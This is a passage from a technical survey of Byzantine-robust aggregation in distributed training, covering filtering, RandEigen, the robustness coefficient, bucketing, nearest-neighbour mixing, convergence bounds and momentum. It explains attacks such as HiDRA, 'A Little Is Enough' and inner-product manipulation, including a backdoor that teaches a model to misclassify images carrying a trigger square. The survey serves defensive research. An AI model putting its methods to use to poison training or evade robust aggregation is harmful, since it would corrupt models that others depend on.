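Their bounds also depend on the total noise σ. If σ is as large as s√d, their Byzantine term becomes εs√(d/m), which is smaller than filtering's s√(ε/m) only if d is below 1/ε. In that case, at ε = 0.1, filtering has the better bound for any model with more than ten parameters.

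### Filtering in practice

Zhu and colleagues tested their filtering and no-regret methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with 20 of 100 workers Byzantine. Both methods performed well under all five attacks, including some that teach the model a specific mistake. The six other rules tested each failed under at least one attack. Krum lost accuracy under an attack designed against it, the trimmed mean failed under two attacks, and the median failed under one.

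Filtering after bucketing did worse than plain filtering, despite its better rate. Each bucket held two workers, so about 36% of the buckets contained a Byzantine worker. In a separate test on MNIST, filtering and no-regret still worked with 40% of the workers Byzantine, although the theory guarantees no-regret only up to 1/6.

The theorem describes filtering the whole gradient vector, but a covariance matrix for a million parameters has a trillion entries. In these experiments, Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the gradient into pieces of 1,000 coordinates and filtered each piece separately, which brings back part of the √d loss. If every piece has an error of s√ε, the total error is s√(εd/1,000). For 262,000 parameters, that is about 16 times the error that filtering the whole vector would allow.

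Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, tested both methods against HiDRA, an attack that exploits the division into pieces and places the Byzantine gradients just below the threshold. They also proposed a filter called RandEigen, which avoids both weaknesses. It compresses each gradient with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. For a network with 262,000 parameters, the compressed gradient has about 1,250 numbers. RandEigen then looks for the direction of largest variance among the compressed gradients and removes the outlying workers. It normally stops when the largest variance no longer changes, instead of using a threshold, and averages the full gradients of the remaining workers. The table shows test accuracy on MNIST, in percent. In the attacks, 20 of the 100 workers are Byzantine.

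| | Average | Filtering in pieces | No-regret in pieces | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Attack on the trimmed mean | 14.7 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| HiDRA | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 93.4 |
| Seconds per round, no attack | < 0.01 | 38 | 36 | 2.5 |

Under the HiDRA attack, models trained with filtering in pieces did no better than random guessing among ten digits. The results were similar when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, on 20 workers. HiDRA reduced accuracy to 44% with filtering in pieces, but RandEigen kept it at 93%. HiDRA was designed to defeat the older filters, so these results do not show how well RandEigen would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

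The guarantee proved for RandEigen is much weaker than its results. The proof requires ε to be at most 1/12 and bounds the error by √20 · (2/ε + 2) · s. This bound doesn't depend on d, but it grows as the corrupt fraction falls. At ε = 0.05 it is 188s, while s√ε is 0.22s. Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first such filter whose running time is nearly proportional to nd, but Zhu and colleagues had already cited two methods from 2019 with nearly linear running times, which they considered hard to implement.

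When there are far fewer workers than parameters, the server can also filter the full gradients without compressing them. The direction v is always a combination of the n received gradients, so the server needs only the inner products between pairs of gradients. For BERT on 20 workers, the filter can run on a 20 × 20 matrix of these products instead of a matrix with 134 million rows. Computing the products takes about n²d operations, as computing Krum's distances does.

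### When parameters outnumber workers and data

Even with a fast algorithm, a hundred gradients are too few to estimate the variance well in a million directions. Suppose there are 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and a million parameters with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. Even if all 100 workers were honest, the largest variance among their gradients would be about 10,000s², because so few vectors always happen to spread widely in some direction. The threshold has to be higher than that, which lets the adversary move the average by roughly 50s.

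The threshold in Zhu and colleagues' theorem includes a factor of 1 + d·log(d)/(εn), or slightly more, to allow for this problem. In this example the threshold is about 3.9 million s², and ten colluders could move the average by more than 600s before the filter reacted, whereas the coordinate-wise median would limit them to about 140s. A server with few workers therefore has to set the threshold from experience, as Zhu and colleagues did in their tests, or use a different stopping rule.

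Even an ideal filter gains much less here than the formula s√ε suggests, because sampling error alone puts the average of the 90 honest gradients about 105s from the true gradient. In the table of rates, the best possible method's sampling term exceeds its Byzantine term whenever d is larger than εn, which is ten in this example. Above that size, the best bound is better than the median's by a factor of about √(εn) = √f regardless of d, or 3.2 with ten Byzantine workers and 1.4 with two. This comparison covers only a single set of gradients, however. Over many rounds with fresh mini-batches, sampling errors partly cancel, while an adversary can push in the same direction every time.

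If the parameters also outnumber all the data points, the bounds barely constrain the final model. With MNIST's 60,000 training images and a million parameters, the sampling term √(d/(nm)) is about 4, so the error in the gradient could be about four times the noise in a single data point's gradient along any one direction. Neural networks still learn from such datasets, which suggests that the worst case is rarely relevant.

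The √d loss is the worst case, which occurs when the noise is equally strong in every direction. In general, the loss is σ/s, the ratio of the total noise to the largest noise in any one direction. If nearly all the noise lies in 100 directions, the ratio is about 10, even for a model with a million parameters. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that measuring robustness by the largest directional variance instead of the total may improve a bound by up to √d.

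When noise is concentrated in a few directions, an adversary can also hide malicious gradients there. *SpectralKrum* (2025) combines Krum with an estimate of the directions in which honest updates usually vary, and compares this combination with eight other rules under seven kinds of attack. The estimate helped when an attack added variance outside these directions, but not when the malicious gradients stayed within them.

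## From a bounded aggregation error to convergence, with similar or different data

Each rule so far came with its own error bound and convergence argument. *Fixing by Mixing* replaced these with a single number per rule, the robustness coefficient κ, and one proof that covers every rule for which κ is finite. The proof also allows honest workers to hold different data, which is normal when the data come from phones or hospitals. Most of the earlier results exclude this case.

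### The robustness coefficient

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors the server receives, S any group of n − f of them, and x̄ the average of that group. The robustness coefficient of a rule F is the smallest κ for which

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (mean squared distance of the vectors in S from x̄)

always holds. It has to hold for every group of n − f vectors because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one. The definition involves no probability distribution, so the honest vectors may differ because of noise, because of different data, or both.

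In the example with seven workers, the honest gradients have a mean of 1.02 and a mean squared distance of 0.074 from it. When the two colluders send 1.4, Krum outputs 1.4, with a squared error of 0.144. This is about twice the mean squared distance, so Krum's κ for seven workers is at least about 2.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), and the proof needs only zeros and ones. Suppose n = 7 and f = 2, and five workers send 0 while two send 1. If the five are honest, their spread is zero, so the rule must output 0. But the honest group could also be the two ones and three of the zeros. Its average is 0.4, and the mean squared distance from that average is 0.24. The output of 0 has a squared error of 0.16, which is two-thirds of 0.24, so κ must be at least 2/3, the value of f/(n − 2f) in this example.

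With n − f zeros and f ones, the second group has average f/(n − f) and spread f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error, f²/(n − f)², by the spread gives f/(n − 2f). As with the breakdown point, no finite κ exists if f is at least n/2.

The table gives the upper bounds on κ for several rules, where r = f/(n − 2f). The last three columns give these bounds when 1%, 10% and 20% of the workers are Byzantine.

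| Rule | Upper bound on κ | 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Krum (disregarding f vectors) | 6(1 + r) | 6.1 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Huber estimator | 2f/(n − 3f) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Smallest possible | r | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* presents the Huber estimator. The server starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it towards the received vectors. Before each move, it shortens the longest differences between the guess and the vectors, so that the 2f farthest vectors all affect the move by the same amount. The bound requires fewer than a third of the workers to be Byzantine.

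As Byzantine workers become rarer, κ shrinks towards zero for the trimmed mean and the Huber estimator, but not for the medians or Krum. This difference comes from the rules themselves, not from weak proofs. Suppose ten honest workers send −1, ten send 1, and a single Byzantine worker also sends 1. The honest average is 0 and the honest spread is 1. Since 11 of the 21 values are 1, the median and Krum both output 1, so their κ is at least 1. The trimmed mean of the same values is only about 0.05. With a thousand honest workers on each side, the median and Krum still output 1.

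None of these bounds depends on the number of parameters, d, because κ measures the error relative to the total spread over all coordinates, which can itself grow in proportion to d. The bounds are therefore consistent with the √d loss of the coordinate-wise rules, but κ doesn't capture the advantage of filtering.

Bareilles and colleagues' 2026 paper *Byzantine Machine Learning* gives better upper bounds on κ for Krum and MultiKrum. For 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, it lowers Krum's bound from 8.0 to 7.8 and proves a bound of 4.4 for MultiKrum when it averages n − f vectors. The smallest possible κ in this case is 0.33.

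It also proves that this version of MultiKrum has a κ of at least 4f/(n − 2f) if fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. For example, suppose four honest workers send −1, twelve send 0, and four Byzantine workers send a number just below 1. The Byzantine numbers are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so MultiKrum keeps them and drops the −1s. It outputs about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is about 1.33 times the spread, so κ is between 1.33 and the upper bound of 4.4. As the fraction of Byzantine workers approaches zero, the upper bound approaches 1, so it doesn't establish whether MultiKrum's κ shrinks to zero as the trimmed mean's does.

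Bareilles and colleagues describe their proof as the first to show that MultiKrum is robust, with robustness defined by κ rather than by the older angle condition used in the 2019 proof. They also score each vector using n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than in the original rule.

### From one round to convergence

Suppose each honest worker computes the exact gradient of its own loss on all its data in every round. (Mini-batch noise adds a floor of its own, which the next section covers.) Let Q be the average of the honest workers' losses and g its gradient at the current parameters. The heterogeneity, G², is a bound on the mean squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and g, and it has to hold at every parameter setting. By the definition of κ, the aggregate R then satisfies

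‖R − g‖² ≤ κG²

If the loss is smooth and L is its largest curvature, a step from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ changes it by at most

⟨g, xₜ₊₁ − xₜ⟩ + (L/2) · ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖²

With a learning rate of 1/L, the step is −R/L. Substituting this and completing the square gives

Q(xₜ₊₁) − Q(xₜ) ≤ ( ‖R − g‖² − ‖g‖² ) / (2L)

The loss therefore falls in every round in which the true gradient is longer than the aggregation error. Rearranging the inequality and using the bound on the error gives

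‖g‖² ≤ κG² + 2L · ( Q(xₜ) − Q(xₜ₊₁) )

Now add this up over T rounds. The intermediate losses cancel, and what remains is the total decrease, which cannot exceed the gap between the initial loss Q(x₀) and the lowest possible loss Q*. The average squared gradient over the T rounds is therefore at most

κG² + 2L · ( Q(x₀) − Q* ) / T

The second term vanishes as training continues, leaving the first as an error floor. The loss need not be convex. Unlike the 2017 theorem about Krum, this one doesn't require the true gradient to exceed the noise at every parameter setting.

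The server still has to choose which of the T models to return. It cannot measure g, so in *Fixing by Mixing* it returns the model at which the aggregate R was shortest. The paper's theorem bounds the squared gradient at that model by

4κG² + 4L · ( Q(x₀) − Q* ) / T

However, the last step of the proof treats the length of the shortest aggregate as the length of the true gradient, and the two can differ by √κ · G. Allowing for this difference raises the bound to 9κG² + 6L(Q(x₀) − Q*)/T.

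A bound on the aggregation error alone cannot give a smaller constant than 9. Suppose the loss is x²/2, whose gradient is x, the learning rate is 1, and the adversary can shift the aggregate by up to 1 in each round. Training starts at x = 3, where the adversary makes the aggregate 2, which moves the model to 1. From then on, the adversary makes the aggregate 2 when the model is at 1 and −2 when it is at −1, so the model alternates between these two points. Every aggregate has length 2, so the server may well return the starting point, where the squared gradient is 9. If the server instead returns the model from a random round, the expected squared gradient is the average already bounded.

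When all honest workers hold the same data, G is zero and the floor disappears. But if the gradients are also exact, a majority vote would work just as well, so the theorem is useful mainly when the data differ.

### How an honest outlier resembles an attacker

Suppose ten hospitals want to estimate the average length of a patient's stay, and two of them may be Byzantine. Eight report an average of 4 days and two report 8 days. If the two reporting 8 are attackers, the right answer is 4. But they may be honest hospitals that treat more serious cases, while two of the other eight are attackers who report 4. The honest average is then (6 · 4 + 2 · 8)/8 = 5 days. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its best answer is 4.5, which is wrong by half a day either way.

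As with the phone users who make different typing errors, collecting more data from each hospital would not help.

This becomes a statement about training if each hospital's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and its own average. *Fixing by Mixing*, adapting an earlier proof by the inventors of bucketing, shows in this way that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

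¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²

For the hospitals, G² is 3 and the bound is 0.25, the square of half a day.

The floor κG² from the convergence proof has the same form as the lower bound. If κ is a fixed multiple of f/(n − 2f), the rule is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be large. With 10% of the workers Byzantine, the trimmed mean's bound on the average squared gradient is 27 times the lower bound, so the gradient norm may be about five times as large as necessary.

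A server that cannot recognize honest outliers also loses accuracy when nobody attacks. Suppose all 20 workers are honest, and 16 send 0 while 4 send 1, so the average is 0.2. If the server has to allow for 4 Byzantine workers, any rule with a finite κ must output 0, and the 4 workers with unusual data have no influence. Ruan and colleagues observed such a loss when they trained on MNIST with 17 honest workers whose data differed greatly. Even with no attack and fairly large mini-batches, the robust rules gave noticeably lower accuracy than the plain average.

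### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, designed attacks that exploit differences between workers' data, and these greatly reduced accuracy under the defences of the time. In one, called Mimic, the Byzantine workers all copy one honest worker. Every vector the server receives is then a correct gradient on real data, but one worker's data count several times.

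Their remedy was bucketing, the random grouping that Zhu and colleagues later combined with filtering. In every round, the server randomly groups the workers into new buckets of s and applies a robust rule to the bucket averages. These averages are more alike than the workers' individual vectors, because averaging s random vectors reduces the expected squared distance to the overall average by a factor of about s.

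Since one Byzantine worker can spoil a whole bucket, each bucket can hold at most n/(2f) workers. If the buckets are somewhat smaller than that, the spread falls to a small multiple of f/n times G². Even a rule whose κ doesn't shrink with f, such as the median, then has an expected squared error of the best possible order.

In the earlier example with 21 workers, suppose ten honest workers send −1, ten send 1, and the Byzantine worker now sends 1,000. The median alone outputs 1, although the honest average is 0. With buckets of three, the server takes the median of seven averages, one of which includes the Byzantine value. In nearly every round the result is ⅓ or −⅓. But in about one round in 840, three buckets happen to contain only workers that sent 1, and the output is 1 again.

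*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which does not depend on chance. The server replaces each received vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, counting the vector itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results. In the example, each average covers 20 of the 21 numbers. The value 1,000 is the farthest from every honest worker's number, so the honest workers' averages all exclude it and equal exactly 0, and the median is also 0. The Byzantine worker can move the output furthest, to 0.2, by sending a number just below 3, which the workers that sent 1 still include in their averages.

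Mixing works because the honest group and the neighbourhood of an honest vector both contain n − f of the n vectors, so they differ in at most f members. A Byzantine vector can enter the neighbourhood only if it is at least as close as the vectors left out. The paper proves that the mixed honest vectors have a mean squared distance from the original honest average of at most 8f/(n − f) times the original spread. If a rule has coefficient κ, then mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

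8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

With 1% of the workers Byzantine, mixing lowers Krum's bound from 6.1 to 0.57. With 20%, it raises the bound from 8 to 18, because the factor 8f/(n − f) is then 2. Mixing improves Krum's guarantee only when the Byzantine share of workers is below a threshold slightly under 10%. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* describes a modified form of mixing that halves the factor, which raises this threshold to about 18%. The trimmed mean already has a κ of the right order, so mixing doesn't improve its guarantee. Mixing also requires the distances between all pairs of vectors, so it takes about as much computation as Krum.

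The paper that introduced mixing objects to bucketing because bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over the shuffles. It argues that attackers have their best opportunity in rounds where the shuffle fails to reduce the spread. It also proves that for any fixed shuffle there are gradients whose spread the shuffle doesn't reduce at all. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because the server reshuffles every round and the attackers cannot know the result in advance. A bound on the average over many rounds is still a guarantee. When the workers use mini-batches, the guarantee for mixing also holds only on average, although the randomness comes from sampling the data and returning a random round's model rather than from the defence.

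*Fixing by Mixing* provides stronger evidence for mixing, from experiments that trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. The digits were distributed very unevenly among the workers, which also used momentum, explained in the next section. The table shows each method's test accuracy, in percent, under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Averaging without Byzantine workers reached 98.0%.

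| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Mixing helped every rule by a wide margin, although 24% of the workers were Byzantine and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement at that level. The trimmed mean gained more than 50 points even though mixing doesn't improve its guarantee. A worst-case coefficient is evidently a poor predictor of how these rules perform under known attacks.

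The geometric median, however, did better with bucketing than with mixing under three of the five attacks, and under a fourth it did best with neither (92.0%, against 81.3% with mixing). All the figures are the highest accuracy reached during 800 training steps, and a server under attack might not be able to tell when accuracy has peaked.

The setting was difficult for bucketing. With four Byzantine workers out of 17, the buckets can hold only two workers each, and up to four of the nine buckets may contain a Byzantine worker. The trimmed mean then discards the four largest and four smallest values and keeps only the middle one, so its figure in the table is the same as the median's.

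In a test on CIFAR-10 with only two Byzantine workers, bucketing combined with either median ended near 10% accuracy under one attack, which is no better than guessing. But the buckets there were apparently as large as the theory allows, so the two Byzantine workers could corrupt two of the five buckets. The paper also measured the actual aggregation error relative to the honest spread during training. The error was consistently lower with mixing and varied less from step to step.

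### When the differences grow with the gradient

The bound G² has to hold at every parameter setting, which rules out even ordinary linear regression. The curvature of a worker's regression loss depends on its data. If two workers have different curvatures, the difference between their gradients grows without limit as the parameters move away from the minimum, so no finite G exists.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore adopted a broader condition, which researchers already used for training without attackers. The mean squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their average g may be as large as

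G² + B² · ‖g‖²

Suppose half the honest workers have the loss x²/2 and the other half have 3x²/2. Their gradients are x and 3x, the average is 2x, and each gradient differs from the average by |x|. The condition therefore holds with G = 0 and B = ½. G can be zero because both losses have their minimum at x = 0, even though the workers have different data. G has to be positive only if the honest workers' gradients differ at a point where their average is zero.

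The convergence proof needs one change. Replacing G² by the larger expression in the inequality for a single round gives

(1 − κB²) · ‖g‖² ≤ κG² + 2L · ( Q(xₜ) − Q(xₜ₊₁) )

and the error floor becomes κG²/(1 − κB²). This requires κB² to be less than 1. If κ is 1, as in the bound for the Huber estimator with 20 workers and four attackers, then B² = 0.5 doubles the floor and B² = 0.9 raises it tenfold.

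The broader condition also lowers the breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give any guarantee if f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one third of the workers when B = 1 and one sixth when B = 2.

The example of zeros and ones helps explain this limit. If the honest group consists of n − 2f zeros and f ones, its spread is (n − 2f)/f times its squared average. Once B² reaches that ratio, the condition allows such a group even with G = 0, and would still allow it if each 1 were a million instead. The server then has no basis for dismissing a minority of f workers, however extreme their gradients. Setting B² equal to (n − 2f)/f and solving for f/n gives the limit, 1/(2 + B²).

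A rule with the smallest possible κ would satisfy κB² < 1 right up to this limit, but the bounds on κ for known rules are too large to guarantee this. For 20 workers and four attackers, the limit allows B² up to 3, but the convergence theorem covers the trimmed mean only if B² is below 0.375.

These limits can be very low for badly scaled problems. If the average loss is strongly convex with smallest curvature λ, and no worker's loss has curvature above L, B² can be as large as 2(L/λ − 1). The breakdown point in that worst case is λ/(2L). When L/λ = 100, this is half a percent of the workers.

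Ruan and colleagues extend the upper bound to mini-batches and momentum, and prove that the floor κG²/(1 − κB²) is tight, meaning that no better floor follows from κ, G and B alone. For the proof, they construct a loss and an aggregation rule that makes the largest error κ allows in every round. The errors add up to a steady drift, as if the server were minimizing a different loss. Because they designed this rule to be as inaccurate as possible, the result doesn't show that the trimmed mean or any other practical rule has an error this large. Their simulation, run with honest workers, has the same limitation because its rule was built to err by exactly the permitted amount. The final error rose with B², as the formula predicts.

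### Faster training with an inexact gradient

The convergence proof uses only a bound on the distance between R and g, so it doesn't depend on how the error arose. R can therefore be treated as an inexact gradient whose squared error has a fixed part, κG², and a part proportional to the squared gradient norm, κB²‖g‖². *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* uses this to apply results from ordinary optimization, where inexact gradients are well studied.

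One benefit is acceleration. For a strongly convex loss, gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/λ. Accelerated methods also use the direction of earlier steps and need only about √(L/λ) rounds. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, that is 10 rounds instead of 100 when L/λ is 100. But reusing earlier steps can also carry errors forward, and in many earlier analyses, the error floor of accelerated methods was larger by a factor of √(L/λ).

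The paper proves that an accelerated method reaches a floor of the same order as gradient descent, as long as κB² is below about √(λ/L). The method needs two sets of gradients per step, which offsets some of the gain from acceleration. Its condition on κB² is also stricter than the one for gradient descent, so it tolerates fewer attackers. In the worst case for B², the tolerable fraction falls from order λ/L to order (λ/L)^1.5, or from about 1% to 0.1% when L/λ = 100, ignoring constants.

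In tests of logistic regression on MNIST, ordinary gradient descent was much slower than the accelerated methods but withstood more attackers. A second method in the paper was also faster than gradient descent and about as robust as it. This method requires the server to have an approximation of the loss, for example from one trusted worker, much as Zhou and colleagues' method uses the server's own data. The number of rounds then depends on how much the curvature of the approximation differs from that of the true loss, and this difference can be much less than L.

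### Saddle points as hiding places

For a non-convex loss, the theorems so far guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. The gradient is also zero at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like the top of a mountain pass. A model stuck there may be far from any minimum.

Without attackers, saddle points are a minor problem. For example, the loss (x² − y²)/2 has a saddle at the origin. If y is slightly positive, gradient descent increases it by more each round, so the model moves away from the saddle faster and faster. A small random push is enough to start this.

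*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that Byzantine workers can keep the model from escaping the saddle even if the server uses a robust rule. Suppose they can shift the aggregate by up to 0.1. At y = 0.05 the true gradient in the y direction is −0.05, and they can change it to +0.05, which sends the model back towards the saddle. They can do this wherever y is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the saddle behaves like a minimum. A small random push doesn't help because it leaves the model inside this region.

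Their remedy, ByzantinePGD, uses larger pushes and repeats them. When the aggregate gradient becomes small, the server moves the parameters by a random amount and continues gradient descent for a limited number of rounds. If the parameters travel beyond a set distance, the server treats this as an escape from a saddle point and resumes training. If they don't, it returns them to where they were before the push and tries another random push. After enough failed attempts, it accepts that point as an approximate minimum. The attackers may know everything else, but they must not be able to predict the server's random numbers.

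Earlier methods for escaping saddle points checked whether the loss had fallen. To do this, the server would need the workers to report their losses, and Byzantine workers could lie. The server can instead measure on its own how far the parameters have moved.

Let Δ be the largest possible aggregation error. Yin and colleagues prove that the method finds a point where the gradient is at most of order Δ and no direction curves downwards by more than order Δ^(2/5). They show that it does so within order 1/Δ² rounds, about as many as ordinary gradient descent needs. They also prove that no algorithm with access only to such inexact gradients can guarantee a gradient below Δ/2 or a downward curvature below (√Δ)/2. For Δ = 0.01, the method may stop at a saddle with a downward curvature of about 0.16, ignoring constants, and no such algorithm can guarantee less than 0.05.

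They applied this to workers whose data come from the same distribution, using the median, the trimmed mean and filtering. But the optimization theorem requires only a fixed bound on the error, so if the honest workers' data differ and B is zero, one can set Δ to √κ · G. The more the data differ, the larger the region around a saddle point in which attackers can hold the model.

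## Small errors repeated over many rounds, and the use of momentum

The convergence proof in the previous section assumes that honest workers compute exact gradients. With mini-batches, their gradients also differ by chance, and an attacker can hide a small bias among these differences. Chance errors partly cancel over many rounds, but a bias in a constant direction accumulates. Over 100 rounds, independent errors of size 1 add up to about 10, while a constant shift of 0.3 adds up to 30.

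A limit on the error in each round doesn't prevent this, as the example with seven workers shows. Suppose the two Byzantine workers copy the lowest honest gradient, 0.6. Early in training, this only makes the steps shorter. Later, the true gradient has shrunk but the noise has not. The right-hand column of the table shows this later stage, assuming every number is 0.9 lower. The honest workers then send −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the Byzantine workers send −0.3.

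| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mean | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Plain average | 0.90 | 0 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.83 | −0.07 |
| Krum | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Each rule makes the same error in both columns. In the second column, the plain average and the median stop the model, while the trimmed mean and Krum move it the wrong way. If these errors recurred in every round, the median would halt training where the honest gradient is still 0.12, and Krum would halt it where the honest gradient is still 0.42.

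### A shift of one standard deviation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this idea into a general attack. The Byzantine workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest workers' values in each coordinate. They then all send the same vector, which differs from the mean by z standard deviations in every coordinate. If all workers sample from the same distribution, the attackers can make both estimates from their own data, without seeing what the honest workers send.

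z should be small enough that some honest workers lie further out than the attackers. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, the attackers need two honest workers beyond them to form a majority. Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.75 for this example, because 4% of Gaussian values exceed it and 4% of 50 is two. (Only 26 of the workers are honest, so the expected number of honest workers beyond the attackers is about one.) For the 12 Byzantine workers out of 51 in their main tests, the same formula gives only about 0.6. Their experiments on preventing convergence used larger values, 1 or 1.5, so the damage did not depend on controlling the median.

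A rough calculation shows why the attack works so well against Krum. Suppose ten of 51 workers are Byzantine and the noise is spread evenly over many coordinates. Two honest gradients then have a squared distance of about 2σ². A vector that is one standard deviation off in every coordinate is about equally far from each honest gradient. If all ten Byzantine workers send this vector, each copy also has nine others at distance zero. Krum adds up 39 squared distances for each vector, which gives about 78σ² for an honest gradient and 60σ² for a Byzantine one.

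The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 20% of workers Byzantine and z = 1. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The paper reports drops of up to 66%, which must be relative to that accuracy, so the last column converts them.

| Rule | Reported drop | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant) | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
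| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The plain average did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. But averaging still isn't safe, since one attacker could send an enormous vector while the others carry out the hidden attack. Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of the workers Byzantine.

The same leeway lets attackers plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a secret signal. In one test, the attackers tried to make the model assign any image with a bright square in the corner to a particular class. With z = 0.2 and 12 of 51 workers Byzantine, a CIFAR-10 model trained with Bulyan classified 51.9% of ordinary images correctly and put 84% of the marked images in the attackers' class. With plain averaging, the figures were 59.1% and 7%. A stronger version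 of the attack on MNIST succeeded against averaging, and the model misclassified every marked image.

### Pointing the aggregate the wrong way

*Fall of Empires* is based on the fact that the direction of the update matters more than its distance from the true gradient. For small steps, the loss falls only if the aggregate and the true gradient have a positive inner product. The paper's attack, inner-product manipulation, tries to make this product negative by having every Byzantine worker send −c times the average honest gradient, for some positive c. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* puts this attack and the earlier one in one formula, in which the attackers send the honest average plus a multiple of some vector. That vector is minus the standard deviations in the earlier attack and minus the honest average in inner-product manipulation.

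An attack with a large c works against the median. If just under half the workers are Byzantine and all of them send very low values, the median is the lowest honest value. *Fall of Empires* proves that the median then points the wrong way on average if each coordinate of the true gradient is small enough compared with its noise. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, each coordinate must be below 0.29 standard deviations of its noise.

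A small c works against Krum because the copies then lie close to the honest gradients as well as to each other. For c = 0.1, the theorem for this case requires more than 884 honest workers, but in tests on CIFAR-10 with only 14 honest and 11 Byzantine workers, Krum failed for c = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. It withstood c = 10, which resembles the enlarged reversed gradients in the 2017 experiments. With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed for c = 0.1 and c = 10, and training made no progress even when the attackers sent only zeros.

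Neither attack disproves a published theorem. The noise condition in Krum's guarantee already fails near a stationary point. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) notes that the condition is sufficient but not known to be necessary, so a violation alone does not prove that a rule will fail, but the attacks show that it can. Bulyan's guarantee allows an error of order σ/√d in each coordinate, which is about one standard deviation of a single coordinate and the size of the shift in *A Little Is Enough*.

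Yin and colleagues' bounds for the median and trimmed mean also still hold. They limit how far the aggregate can be from the true gradient, but when the true gradient is short, the aggregate can be within that limit and still point the wrong way. In their setting, honest workers also use all their data in every round, so attackers have much less noise in which to hide errors than they would with mini-batches of 50.

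*Fall of Empires* says that the earlier guarantees are correct but insufficient. But its introduction asserts that the attacks can succeed even when the earlier theorems' assumptions hold. This can't be right for Krum, because the noise condition (with the small correction described earlier) ensures a positive inner product.

### Why the server has to remember who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that better aggregation within each round cannot solve the problem. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if the workers' names were shuffled in each round. This includes all the rules discussed so far, as well as methods in which the server remembers earlier aggregates but not which worker sent which vector.

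The proof constructs two training problems that such a server cannot tell apart. Let λ be the curvature of the loss and let p = ε/6.

1. In the first problem, all workers are honest. At the parameter x, each worker's gradient is λx − σ/√p with probability p, and λx otherwise. The average gradient is λx − σ√p, so the minimum is at x = σ√p/λ.
2. In the second problem, honest workers always send λx, so the minimum is at zero. In each round, the adversary draws at random how many workers would have sent the rare value in the first problem, and has that many Byzantine workers send it.

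Suppose there are 1,000 workers and up to 100 may be Byzantine. Then p is 1/60, and about 17 workers send the rare value in a typical round. The two minima are 0.13σ/λ apart, and the server cannot determine which one is right, however long it trains. The adversary would fail only if it had to imitate more than 100 rare values in one round, which practically never happens. In general, the error in the loss for such a method is at least of order εσ²/λ on one of the two problems.

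If the server knows the workers' names, it can tell the two problems apart, because every worker sends the rare value about once in 60 rounds in the first problem, while 900 workers never send it in the second. But if the adversary can corrupt different workers in every round, the names carry no information, and the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

The other option is to reduce σ with larger mini-batches. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, calculate that the mini-batch size would have to be proportional to the number of rounds, T. Over 10,000 rounds, each worker would then compute on the order of 100 million gradients instead of 10,000.

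### Worker momentum

Momentum is a standard technique in which each step uses a running average of recent gradients. Usually the server keeps this average. For protection against Byzantine workers, each worker keeps its own and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

mᵢ ← (1 − w) · mᵢ + w · gᵢ

Here w is the weight of the newest gradient, and 1/w is roughly the number of rounds the average covers. The server applies a robust rule to m₁, …, mₙ. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* credits an earlier experimental paper with first observing that this helps against both attacks.

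The gradient from k rounds ago has weight w(1 − w)ᵏ. Independent errors add up by their squares, so the noise in an honest worker's average has variance

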